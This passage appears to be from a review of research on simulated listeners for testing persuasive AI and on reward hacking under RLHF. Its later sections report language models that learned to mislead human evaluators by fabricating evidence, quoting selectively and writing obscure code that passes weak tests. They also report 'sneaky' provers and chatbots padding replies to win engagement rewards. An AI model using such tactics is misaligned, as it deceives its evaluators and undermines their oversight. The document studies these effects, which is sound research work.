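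In that test, a hidden human operator chose the wording of the agent's messages and could have improved its results. Hiraoka, Neubig and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of a Fully Automatic Cooperative Persuasive Dialogue System*, removed the operator and tested the agents on 13 people, most of them new participants. Framing again did better than the other two.

### Persuading residents to leave before a wildfire

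Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *DiPS*, built a chat operator that urges residents to evacuate before a wildfire reaches them. They derived five persuasion styles, one for each of five residents, from recorded conversations in which people played the operator and experimenters played the residents. Each style supplied example exchanges that a language model, GPT-4o-mini, drew on to write the operator's next message.

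DiPS, short for Dialogue Policy Selection, can change style at every turn. It converts the resident's recent messages into a list of numbers and passes the list to a value function, which estimates how likely each style is to lead to an evacuation. DiPS then uses the style with the highest estimate. The value function was trained on recorded conversations, with a reward of 1 if the resident finally agreed to leave and 0 otherwise. Simulated residents were used to test DiPS but not to train it.

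The team compared DiPS with two simpler operators that used the same language model. The zero-shot operator had only brief instructions. The retrieval operator also saw examples of what successful operators had said, taken from all the recordings. Each operator had three conversations with each simulated resident. In the human study, each participant picked a character to play and talked to all three operators in random order. The table shows how many conversations ended with the resident agreeing to leave.

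| Resident | Simulated: zero-shot | Simulated: retrieval | Simulated: DiPS | People: zero-shot | People: retrieval | People: DiPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Lindsay | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 | 13/15 | 10/15 | 14/15 |
| Niki | 3/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ross | 1/3 | 0/3 | 1/3 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 2/6 |
| Ana | 1/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 4/6 | 6/6 |
| Ben | 3/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 | 7/8 | 7/8 | 6/8 |
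| Mary | 3/3 | 3/3 | 0/3 | 6/8 | 2/8 | 7/8 |
| Mia | 3/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 | 4/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 |
| Tom | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| **Total** | **22/27 (81%)** | **21/27 (78%)** | **17/27 (63%)** | **42/54 (78%)** | **35/54 (65%)** | **44/54 (81%)** |

DiPS came last in simulation but first with people. Zhang and colleagues report human success rates of 74% for zero-shot, 68% for retrieval and 79% for DiPS. These figures average the success rates of the nine characters, so Tom, played by two people, counts as much as Lindsay, played by 15. Counting every conversation equally gives the same order, but DiPS then beats the zero-shot operator by only two conversations out of 54.

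Chance could explain that reversal. If every conversation is treated as independent, the 95% interval for DiPS's lead over the zero-shot operator runs from about −42 to +5 percentage points in simulation and from −11 to +19 with people. The retrieval operator led DiPS by 15 points in simulation but trailed it by 17 with people, which is harder to explain by chance. Much of this change came from Mary, a 77-year-old who has a small dog and needs a van to leave.

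Across all three operators, simulated residents agreed to leave in 74% of conversations and people in 75%. These averages are close because the simulator's errors mostly cancelled out. It understated the agreement rate with DiPS by about 18 points and overstated the rate with retrieval by 13. A team that checked only the average would have missed both errors.

The two halves of the study also measured success differently. Human annotators read the simulated transcripts and decided whether the resident would leave, while human participants reported whether the operator had convinced them. The team also tried GPT-4o-mini as a judge of the simulated conversations. It agreed with the annotators 72% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.42 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The model was stricter than the annotators, often because it counted conditional agreement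 as uncertain, but it also ranked DiPS last.

The participants were only playing residents, so their homes were not in danger and they gave up nothing by agreeing to leave. The comparison therefore shows how closely a language model's role-play of a resident matches people's role-play, and is weaker evidence of how residents would behave in a real fire. The simulated residents were also instructed to agree once the operator had addressed their concerns and not to keep asking for details, while the human participants had more freedom in how they responded. The operators succeeded 77 to 84% of the time when participants followed the expected script, but only 47 to 60% of the time when they made new demands or otherwise departed from it.

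One participant playing Ross, a van driver stranded with elderly passengers, asked for a rescue vehicle, but the zero-shot operator kept ordering him to evacuate on his own. The three automated operators convinced 9 of the 18 people who played Ross, while human operators in earlier research had convinced him in 27 of 29 conversations.

### Repairing the simulator

After seeing these results, Zhang and colleagues gave the simulated residents firmer requirements. Ross now needed a concrete transport plan, and Bob, who was busy working, needed the operator to weigh the danger of staying against what he would lose by leaving work. They simplified the judge's instructions, which raised its agreement with a human judge to about 90%. They also added a description of the chosen style and of residents' likely concerns to the DiPS prompt.

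In 50 new simulated conversations per operator, DiPS succeeded 92% of the time, zero-shot 88% and retrieval 78%. The three ranked in the same order with people. However, the team had changed the simulator, the judge and DiPS together, so the result does not show that the simulator had improved. They also tested DiPS without the written descriptions, a version much closer to the one people had talked to. It succeeded 80% of the time according to the main results and 84% according to the appendix, both below the zero-shot operator. The repaired simulator may therefore still have underrated the original DiPS.

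The researchers had also seen the human ranking before they made the repairs. A fair test would have new participants talk to the new operators, and the team plans to run one. It would help to include Michelle, a homeowner determined to stay, who is missing from the human results. Even the improved DiPS convinced the simulated Michelle only 60% of the time.

### A listener that only facts could move

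The simulated bargainers gave in too easily. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem with a simulated listener that cared only about facts. They were studying whether o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, could work out what someone knows and wants and plan its arguments accordingly.

In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects and the target knows five. The target starts out favouring a different proposal. It would switch to the persuader's choice if it learned two particular facts, but to the remaining proposal if it learned everything, so the persuader has to choose which facts to reveal.

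Random disclosure seldom works. Two of the nine facts are necessary and two others spoil the result. A persuader who reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both spoiling facts, and the bracketed term is the chance of then revealing both necessary facts. The result peaks at about 7.5%, with six disclosures.

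In the first experiment, the target was a program that always chose the best proposal given its assigned values and the facts it had. It answered questions honestly but never volunteered information. Persuaders could see what the target knew and valued in the revealed condition, but had to ask in the hidden condition. The second experiment replaced the program with people who were assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing well. In the third, people used their own values, which the team estimated from a survey.

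| Target | Target's knowledge and values | Human persuaders succeeded | o3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Rational program | Revealed | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 34% of 44 games | 51% of 43 games |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 35% of 62 games | 66% of 35 games |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 37% of 57 games | 43% of 23 games |
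| People with their own values | Revealed | 54% of 48 games | 94% of 18 games |

When the program's knowledge and values were hidden, o3 did no better than chance and human persuaders did far better. When the targets were people, human persuaders no longer led in the hidden condition, but o3's lead over them was not statistically significant in either experiment. o3 did significantly better than human persuaders only when the targets' knowledge and values were revealed, a condition in which it had also beaten them against the program.

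The first experiment had 124 human persuaders and about 200 games in each cell. Moore and colleagues excluded more than half the games in each of the next two experiments. In the second, 152 participants produced 413 games. The team removed 47 unfinished games and 182 in which the target's first choice, made before any message arrived, did not fit the assigned values, leaving 184. In the third, 79 participants produced 422 games. The team removed 52 unfinished games and 224 in which the first choice did not fit the values from the survey, leaving 146. These exclusions removed the targets who had reasoned least like the program, so careless participants are unlikely to explain o3's success.

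The team also calculated what the program would have chosen after each conversation with a person. In the hidden condition of the second experiment, o3 persuaded 51% of people, but the facts it disclosed would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. Both figures are based on the same messages, so the difference must come from how the listeners responded.

Moore and colleagues offer several explanations. When two proposals looked equally good, the program always kept its first choice, while a person might switch as a favour to the persuader. People also volunteered what they knew and wanted, so o3 had less need to ask. It asked the program 4.7 questions per game in the hidden condition but asked people with assigned values only 0.4. However, if o3 had only used this information to pick the right facts, those facts would have persuaded the program too, so some of its success must have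 come from other things, such as changing how much weight people gave to different concerns. In one conversation, for example, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

People who were persuaded had not necessarily made a mistake. In the second experiment, people made the same choice the program would have made 61% of the time. In another 20% of games, their choice was different but looked equally good given the facts they had. In the remaining 19%, their choice served their assigned values better once all the facts were counted.

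### When errors change the ranking

If a simulated listener overstated every strategy's score by 20 points, the best strategy would still come first. The ranking can change when the error differs between strategies, as when a listener is too easy for one strategy and too hard for another. The imitator that Lewis and colleagues used seldom walked away, which favoured stubborn bargaining. The rational program responded only to facts, so other forms of persuasion had no effect on it.

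This affects which strategies researchers should test on people. If Zhang and colleagues had tested only the winner of their first simulation, they would have dropped DiPS. If Lewis and colleagues had tested only their simulation's winner, they would have kept their combined version and missed that planning alone did better with people.

Safety checks have the same problem. A company that used the rational program to measure how persuasive o3 is when it knows nothing about its listener would have found a 6% success rate and might never have run a human test. A simulated listener that was too easy to persuade would instead cause a false alarm, which a human test could correct.

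### Recent persuaders with simulated results

Gains from training directly on a language-model listener can disappear when the listeners are people, as they did for the chat assistant that Suh and colleagues trained. Two other 2026 papers report large improvements in persuading simulated listeners.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a persuader using rewards read directly from the simulated listener. After each reply, they asked the listener three yes-or-no questions in a temporary copy of the conversation, including whether it felt more open to the proposal than before. For each question, they subtracted the listener's probability of answering no from its probability of answering yes. They rewarded the persuader when the average of these differences rose, and also for the final outcome. The persuader won full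 acceptance in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without the questions.

The team also gave its listeners rules for resisting pressure. A listener becomes permanently resistant to a strategy that the persuader has used more than twice without progress. This should discourage the repeated demands that Lewis and colleagues saw, but the designers chose the limit of two and did not measure it in people. The policy also worked on language models it was not trained with, but these may share the weaknesses of the models used in training. In a human test, researchers would have to ask people the three questions, and asking might itself affect the conversation.

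In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) trained a fundraising agent for Save the Children. The agent estimates the listener's personality at each turn and chooses among 27 persuasive strategies. The team tested each version in 240 simulated conversations and reports that estimating personality increased the agent's total reward.

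In one of their sample conversations, a simulated donor starts talking like a fundraiser. When the agent asks how much it would like to give, the donor asks whether $2 would feel comfortable and explains how many children the money could feed. The system labels this reply as an offer to donate. In the human conversations the project started from, some people agreed to donate and then gave nothing, so a test with people would need to measure what they gave as well as what they promised.

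## Do simulated listeners change their minds as people do?

The studies of bargainers, evacuation operators and o3 compared simulation with people only after someone had built a strategy. Researchers can also test the simulated listener before they train anything on it. They measure what a group of people believe, give each person and a simulated listener with the same starting belief the same message, and compare how much their beliefs change. If the listener doesn't respond to ordinary messages as people do, researchers have little reason to trust a tactic learned from it.

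### One simulated listener for each person

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared belief changes in 391 people in the UK with those simulated by six language models. People rated their agreement with statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments on each topic, and then rated their agreement again. Each model simulated every person based on their demographics, personality, familiarity with the topic and actual first rating.

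Five of the six models showed no significant lean towards agreement or disagreement, partly because their errors cancelled out. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average lean, 0.01 points, but its predictions of people's second ratings were off by 0.82 points on average. The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash, was off by 0.64. Having each person's real first rating also made the task easier, because many people did not change their minds and copying their first rating would have predicted their second exactly.

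When the models had to guess the first rating from the rest of the profile, all six produced second ratings that differed systematically from people's. This is a problem for longer simulations, in which each round starts from beliefs the model produced in the previous one. Pohl and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy "simulation drift".

The models changed their views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. A policy trained on such a listener could get a little reward from almost any message, whereas real people would often keep their views and occasionally change them a lot. The models' rankings of how convincing the comments were had almost no correlation with people's rankings. People also disagreed with one another about which comments were convincing, so their rankings would have been hard to predict even with a good simulator. But each model tended to rank the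 same comments highly whichever person it was playing, so a policy could learn a single style of argument that works on nearly every simulated listener but on far fewer people.

### Following belief message by message

Ratings taken only before and after a conversation don't show when a belief changed. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) built PersuasionTrace to record this, and describe it in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. This study is separate from the experiments with the rational program, which Jared Moore also led. In each of its 255 completed rounds, one person discussed one proposition with GPT-5 and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 at the start, after each message from GPT-5 and at the end. GPT-5 argued for the proposition if the person started at 50 or below, and against it otherwise.

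People's beliefs moved significantly further in GPT-5's direction than they did when people discussed an unrelated topic. That comparison is necessary because GPT-5 always argued towards the side of the scale farther from a person's first rating. Someone who carelessly gave too low a rating at first would probably give a higher one next time, which would look like persuasion. However, only nine people had the unrelated conversation.

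The team used a clustering algorithm to look for patterns in 84 rounds about one proposition, that social media are making people stupid. The algorithm separated 44 people who barely changed their views from 40 who shifted a long way early on and then drifted partly back. The average final shifts were 0.04 and 0.44, or about 4 and 44 points out of 100 if 1 is the full scale. The average across all 84 people, about 23 points, is typical of neither group.

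The algorithm was set to find two groups, so it would have returned two whatever the data looked like. Moore and colleagues say that the split mostly reflects how much people's beliefs changed overall. People who started with a stronger belief in the proposition were more likely to be in the group that changed, perhaps because their belief had more room to drop. The repeated questions may also have affected the answers, since people who have just stated a belief may want to stay consistent with it.

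### A listener with explicit beliefs

The team also built a simulated listener around a Bayesian network, a set of linked statements with probabilities that specify how belief in one depends on belief in others. They made one network for each of 27 propositions. For each network, a language model suggested four related beliefs (for example, that short videos reduce attention span) and the links between them. Another language model scored every combination of true and false values, and the team calculated the network's probabilities from those scores. After the team removed unusable links and beliefs, the networks averaged 3.45 related beliefs.

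The listener handles each message in three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate claims. It scores each claim for how strongly it supports the persuader's goal, how relevant it is to each belief, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or the speaker's credibility.
2. The program raises or lowers the probabilities in the network according to those scores.
3. A language model writes the listener's reply, based on the new probabilities and the conversation so far.

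In step 2, the support score *p* runs from 0 to 1, and the program converts it to *u* = 2(*p* − 0.5), which is positive for claims that help the persuader. A force *f* combines the claim's relevance with the listener's susceptibility to that kind of rhetoric. The program then multiplies the odds of the belief by

1 + *fu* if *u* is positive, or 1 / (1 + *f*|*u*|) if *u* is negative.

Suppose the listener gives a 40% probability that short videos reduce attention span, and the persuader makes a claim in favour of this with *p* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.5. Then *u* is 0.8 and the multiplier is 1.4. The odds rise from 0.67 to 0.93, a probability of about 48%. The links in the network pass some of this change on to the proposition about social media.

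Each simulated listener responds to only one kind of rhetoric: logic, emotion or credibility. The human data offer little support for the listener moved by credibility. In 32 rounds under the standard conditions, messages that relied more on the speaker's credibility tended to persuade less, though the team treats this result as exploratory. The networks' beliefs and probabilities came from language models, not from records of people, so any resemblance to people has to be tested.

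### Four tests of the listener

Moore and colleagues compared the network with two simpler listeners. One was an ordinary language model told to play the listener, and the other also had a description of the network in its prompt.

| Test | Bayesian network | Prompted model | Prompted model with network description | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, out of 100 | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
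| Replay error (lower is better) | 0.1429 | 0.1454 | 0.1450 | 0.1507 |
| Difference in movement when the persuader argues for or against | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 | – |
| Rank of a naive persuader among six | 6th | 2nd | 1st | – |

GPT-5.4, a language model, assigned the human-likeness scores after reading 50 rounds of each kind along with the belief ratings. Real people scored only 80, slightly below the network, so a high score means that GPT-5.4 rated the conversation as plausible, not that a person would have reacted the same way.

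Replay error compares the simulated listeners with real outcomes. Here "replay" means rerunning a person's round with a simulated listener, not running a learned policy on people. For the social media proposition, the team had also asked people about the related beliefs before and after the conversation. They gave each simulated listener a real person's starting beliefs, ran a new conversation, and compared the result with that of a held-out person who had started with similar beliefs. The error averages three differences: the final belief about the proposition, the final related beliefs, and how far the related beliefs moved.

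The three simulated listeners were only 0.0025 apart on this measure, although the language-model judge had scored them as much as 17 points apart. Moore and colleagues describe the result as a pilot signal because it covers one proposition and the human benchmark is based on 76 rounds.

All three listeners also had a lower error than the human benchmark, which used people to predict other people. A listener can have a low replay error by responding typically, even if it never shows the range of reactions that people do, so a lower error than the benchmark does not make it more humanlike. Suppose three people with the same starting beliefs move by 0, 20 and 40 points. Using one of them to predict another gives an average error of about 27 points, while a listener that always moves 20 points has an average error of about 13.

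The naive persuader was a program that repeated one sentence every turn, saying that the proposition was true or that it was false. Both prompted models shifted their beliefs further in response to this program than to GPT-5. In one case, a prompted model's belief that governments should have the right to censor the internet started at 0.03. It stayed at 0.03 with GPT-5 but rose to 0.92 with the naive persuader.

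The team then ran the naive program and five advanced language models against all three listeners. The program ranked first or second with the prompted models and last with the network. A company trying to identify the most persuasive or most dangerous system would therefore get a different answer depending on the listener it used. Nobody tested the naive program on people, so its rank with them is unknown. But in *Deal or No Deal?*, repeating a demand worked on the simulated bargainer and drove people away.

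### Emotion, credibility and conformity

A simulator can misjudge which arguments work, as well as how far people move. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight language models on 3,016 pairs of these replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. The models played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong about 41 to 46% of the replies, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.08 to 0.18.

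The models gave too little weight to emotion. Replies that used only emotional appeals had persuaded 42% of posters but only persuaded the models 24% of the time. These replies made up 1% of the sample, or about 60, so the size of this gap is uncertain. The models gave too much weight to credibility, meaning personal experience, expertise or authoritative sources. The roughly 900 replies that combined credibility with logic and emotion had persuaded 57% of posters, but persuaded the models 66% of the time. People on the forum were also more persuaded by replies that brought in new material, whereas the models were more persuaded by replies that stayed close to the original post.

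Changing the prompt can also make the same model look too easily persuaded or too resistant. All eight models that Chen and colleagues tested were more resistant when asked to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer than when asked to play the poster. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the poster, it wrongly accepted a reply in 38% of its judgements and wrongly rejected a reply in 8%. When it was an observer, those figures were 9% and 38%.

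The forum's labels are imperfect too. A reply counted as a failure in the sample may have persuaded the poster later in the discussion, and a mark can mean anything from a small concession to a complete change of mind.

Models also seem to conform more than people do. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment in which people rated a political statement, saw other participants' ratings and could then revise their own. Twelve language models took the place of 341 participants, using the participants' demographics and personality scores. They measured conformity as the correlation between how far a participant started from the others' average and how far they then moved towards it. The correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, reaching 0.55.

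The models had to supply their own first ratings, which correlated with people's at no more than 0.31, so some of the difference may come from that initial mismatch. Still, a tactic that tells people what everyone else thinks would probably look stronger in such a simulation than it is with real people.

### Customers who make it easy

Zhou and colleagues compared 451 people with 31 simulators in a customer-service study. They rated similarity to people on an index from 0 to 100, which combined measures of communication style, information sharing, requests for clarification, reactions to errors, task outcomes and ratings of the agent. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. The service agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

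The simulated customers were too cooperative partly because they gave out their details all at once. Very short messages made up 29% of people's turns but 1% of GPT-4o's. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, saw a similar difference in conversations about travel, cooking and learning a skill. People tended to work through a task step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start. These simulations would give little opportunity to use a tactic that relies on drawing information out of someone gradually.

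Zhou and colleagues found it harder to make the simulators more realistic than to describe their flaws. When they wrote their findings into one simulator's prompt, some of its behaviour became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. A simulator's index also may not reveal the error that matters most for a particular tactic. The best simulator, for example, scored 87 for sharing information but only 45 for communication style.

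### When a policy exploits the simulator

These checks can rule out a simulator. A simulated listener that gives in to one repeated sentence is a poor test of persuaders, however realistic its replies sound. But a simulator that passes has matched people only in the kinds of conversation the check included, so a policy trained on it can still be affected by the extrapolation error that Dezfouli and colleagues warned about in the reward games.

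A simulator can reproduce its data perfectly and still mispredict the effect of a new policy. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, give the example of a shop whose old system recommended two items equally often. One item led to a purchase 80% of the time and the other 20%, so half of all visits ended in a purchase. Suppose developers label each recorded customer "bought" or "left" and train a simulator to act out the label. Half of the simulated customers will buy, as in the records. If a new policy always recommends the better item, 80% of real customers will buy, but the simulated figure will stay at 50% because the label determines whether a customer buys, whatever the shop recommends. Describing customers only by traits they had before the conversation avoids this particular error.

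Testing a trained policy with other simulators can reveal some of the ways it exploits the one it was trained against. Suh and colleagues found that assistants trained against role-playing models did much worse with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages. The assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator also did well with the role-playing models. In *LOGIGEN*, the agent trained on a more varied simulated customer kept its score when a different model played the customer. To catch a weakness that all the simulators share, researchers need to show people some of the messages the trained policy sends and compare their reactions with the simulator's predictions.

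## Do models trained against a stand-in for human raters mislead real raters?

A reward model is a neural network that developers fit to human ratings and then use in place of the raters, because training a language model takes far more judgements than people could supply. Unlike a simulated listener, it only has to score answers, not hold a conversation. Training against a reward model is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a raw language model into an assistant.

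Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe a typical reward model, which Meta used to train chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Raters compare two replies to the same message and pick the more engaging one. The network gives each reply a score *r*, and the developers adjust it until the scores predict the raters' picks. The predicted probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

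1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. The developers then train the chat model to produce replies with high scores.

Training a model against a stand-in for human raters can raise the model's score without improving its answers, which researchers call reward hacking. As with other simulated users, the answers may exploit a weakness that the stand-in shares with people, such as being too easily impressed by length or confidence, or only an accidental pattern that the stand-in learned from the ratings.

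Some well-known research on reward hacking can't be used to distinguish these cases because it involved no human raters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that as training continues, the reward model's score keeps rising while true performance peaks and then falls. But as *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, they measured true performance with a second reward model standing in for people.

### Wrong answers that people accepted

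*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first direct test of whether RLHF makes a model better at misleading people when nobody intends it to. It used tasks with known right answers to measure correctness separately from what human evaluators believed.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The team trained one version against a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another against a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program. The team had too few human ratings to fit a reward model for this task. They had noticed that evaluators usually checked programs with a few simple tests of their own, so they rewarded programs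 that passed the two simplest available tests. This reward's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation between different evaluators' verdicts (0.63).

The evaluators were 35 experienced English readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program. For 250 questions per task, they judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

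| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. In the first reading set-up, evaluators judged the trained model's answers less accurately than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the model's accuracy can't explain the increase. Evaluators also didn't seem to be trying less hard. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the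 trained model. The programming result is the weakest statistically, because it depends on ten students (p = 0.049 when the team compared each student's error rates before and after).

Wen and colleagues also looked for the tactics behind these results. Before training, the reading model invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, its invented evidence was more convincing and included statistics. It also quoted the passage selectively and defended one answer throughout, whereas the untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other.

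The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, which made errors harder to find by reading. Evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but the evaluator caught its error. The team identified these tactics by reading examples and did not vary them one at a time to see which ones misled people.

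As a control, the team trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### A judge that had not seen the story

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, an ICLR blog post, challenges the claim that the study used ordinary RLHF. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll had planned to build on the study. When they inspected its code, they found that the reward models in the reading task were not given the passage and scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself.

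During training, the model saw only the start of each passage, because the code cut its input to about 480 tokens (words or pieces of words) while the passages averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. Neither the model nor the reward model could usually identify the right answer, so training could reward little except sounding right. When the critics reran the original code, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

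They then repeated the version based on Chatbot Arena votes and gave both models access to the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model that could handle longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

In another run, the critics shortened the passages again but kept the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so by their definition the reward hacking had already disappeared. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the older model or the old prompts must have contributed to the original pattern. The critics' definition is also narrow, because people can be misled more often even if accuracy stays the same, which is roughly what Wen and colleagues reported.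 The critics did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether this run's outputs would have misled people.

According to ICLR Blogposts, Wen and colleagues responded that the missing information was part of the design, since real raters also work with limited information. They have also said that they never prompted the model to deceive or rewarded it for deceiving people, and that training software often shortens long inputs. The point about raters has some merit, since a 5,000-token passage takes roughly 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace and the evaluators had three. But the evaluators could at least search the passage for a quotation, which the reward model could not do. Wen and colleagues also described their training as standard in the paper, without mentioning that the reward model had no access to the passage.

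The critique weakens the study as evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but the human results still hold. A model that could rarely work out the right answer learned to produce arguments that scored well with a network standing in for human raters, and people then accepted its wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often. Even if the training was unusual, what the model learned from a simulated judge carried over to real ones.

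The programming result is less affected. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense ones. The critics did not retrain the programming model, and they doubted that these limits explained most of the effect.

In an earlier experiment, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*) deliberately produced similar transfer by training a model to solve school mathematics problems in two roles. The model earned reward in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that a smaller model accepted as correct, and in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that the smaller model accepted. Over successive rounds, people working under time pressure became worse at judging the sneaky solutions and better at judging the helpful ones. Training a model to convince a smaller model can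 therefore make people better or worse at judging its outputs, depending on what the training rewards.

### High scores that people did not share

In other experiments, the stand-in's scores improved but people's did not. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite 23 college application essays five times each, using feedback and scores from another copy of GPT-3.5. The team also recruited 23 people with humanities backgrounds, and three of them scored each draft using the same criteria. The model's scores climbed well above people's, which fell in the last round. With GPT-4 in both roles, the gap was smaller and people's scores were still rising towards the end.

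The gap between the judge's scores and people's was clear when the writer and the judge, two copies of the same model, had the same record of earlier drafts, but it was not statistically significant when one had a longer record than the other. When GPT-3.5 judged each draft without the history, its scores stayed close to people's. This suggests an easy check, in which a fresh copy of the judge scores the final drafts on their own. The check would not catch a weakness that the fresh copy shares with the original judge.

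Reward models can also exaggerate real improvements. Before launching its chat characters, Meta compared each new version with the previous one. Human raters preferred the new version 50.2 to 52.5% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher 53.6 to 57.6% of the time. The reward model's smallest margin above 50% (3.6 points) was larger than the human raters' largest (2.5 points), so the effect ratio was at least 1.4 for every version. However, the raters and the reward model evaluated different sets of conversations.

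After the launch, Nie and colleagues tested eight versions in week-long A/B tests on real users, and seven increased engagement. The exception, version 12, had one of the strongest reward-model results. On messages from users, the reward model scored its replies higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time. But in the live test, the amount of engagement among active users fell by 2.9%, and the share of users who engaged hardly changed.

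Another warning sign was that the reward model preferred version 12 only 43.7% of the time on messages from Meta's internal testers. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the model to produce responses that the reward model couldn't score reliably, much like the extrapolation error in the reward games. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a danger sign. The next three versions did better, but a threshold based on one clear failure in eight versions is only a rough guide. The seven successful versions may also have appealed to users without serving them well, because engagement doesn't measure benefit.

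### When people like the answer too

The same model can show an accidental pattern and also draw a real response from people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would give a reply a heart. They used it, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train two chatbots. In a live A/B test with a million prompts per version, the more lightly trained chatbot received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the more heavily trained one 28% more.

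The heavily trained chatbot also began saying goodbye unnecessarily, because people often give hearts at the end of a conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. In the training data, such replies were about twice as likely as average to get a heart. If that ratio still held, the extra goodbyes would account for only about 2 points of the 28% increase. Most of the rest probably came from the chatbot's more cheerful tone, which real users rewarded.

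People may have given more hearts because they enjoyed the warmer replies, so the increase doesn't show that anyone was misled. But the heavily trained chatbot's score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 16%. The team calculated a 95% interval of about 19% to 37% for the increase in hearts, treating every prompt as independent. The experiment assigned versions to users rather than to individual prompts, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

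Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured what people gained from an answer as well as whether they liked it. They trained two versions of a shopping chatbot on the preferences of a language model that played the customer and judged the service. For one version, the simulated customer judged the service straight after the conversation. For the other, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the product it had bought met its needs. The team then assigned each of 200 people to shop with one of the chatbots. Each person had a requirement to meet, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about the products' features.

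| Measure | Immediate verdicts | Verdicts after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
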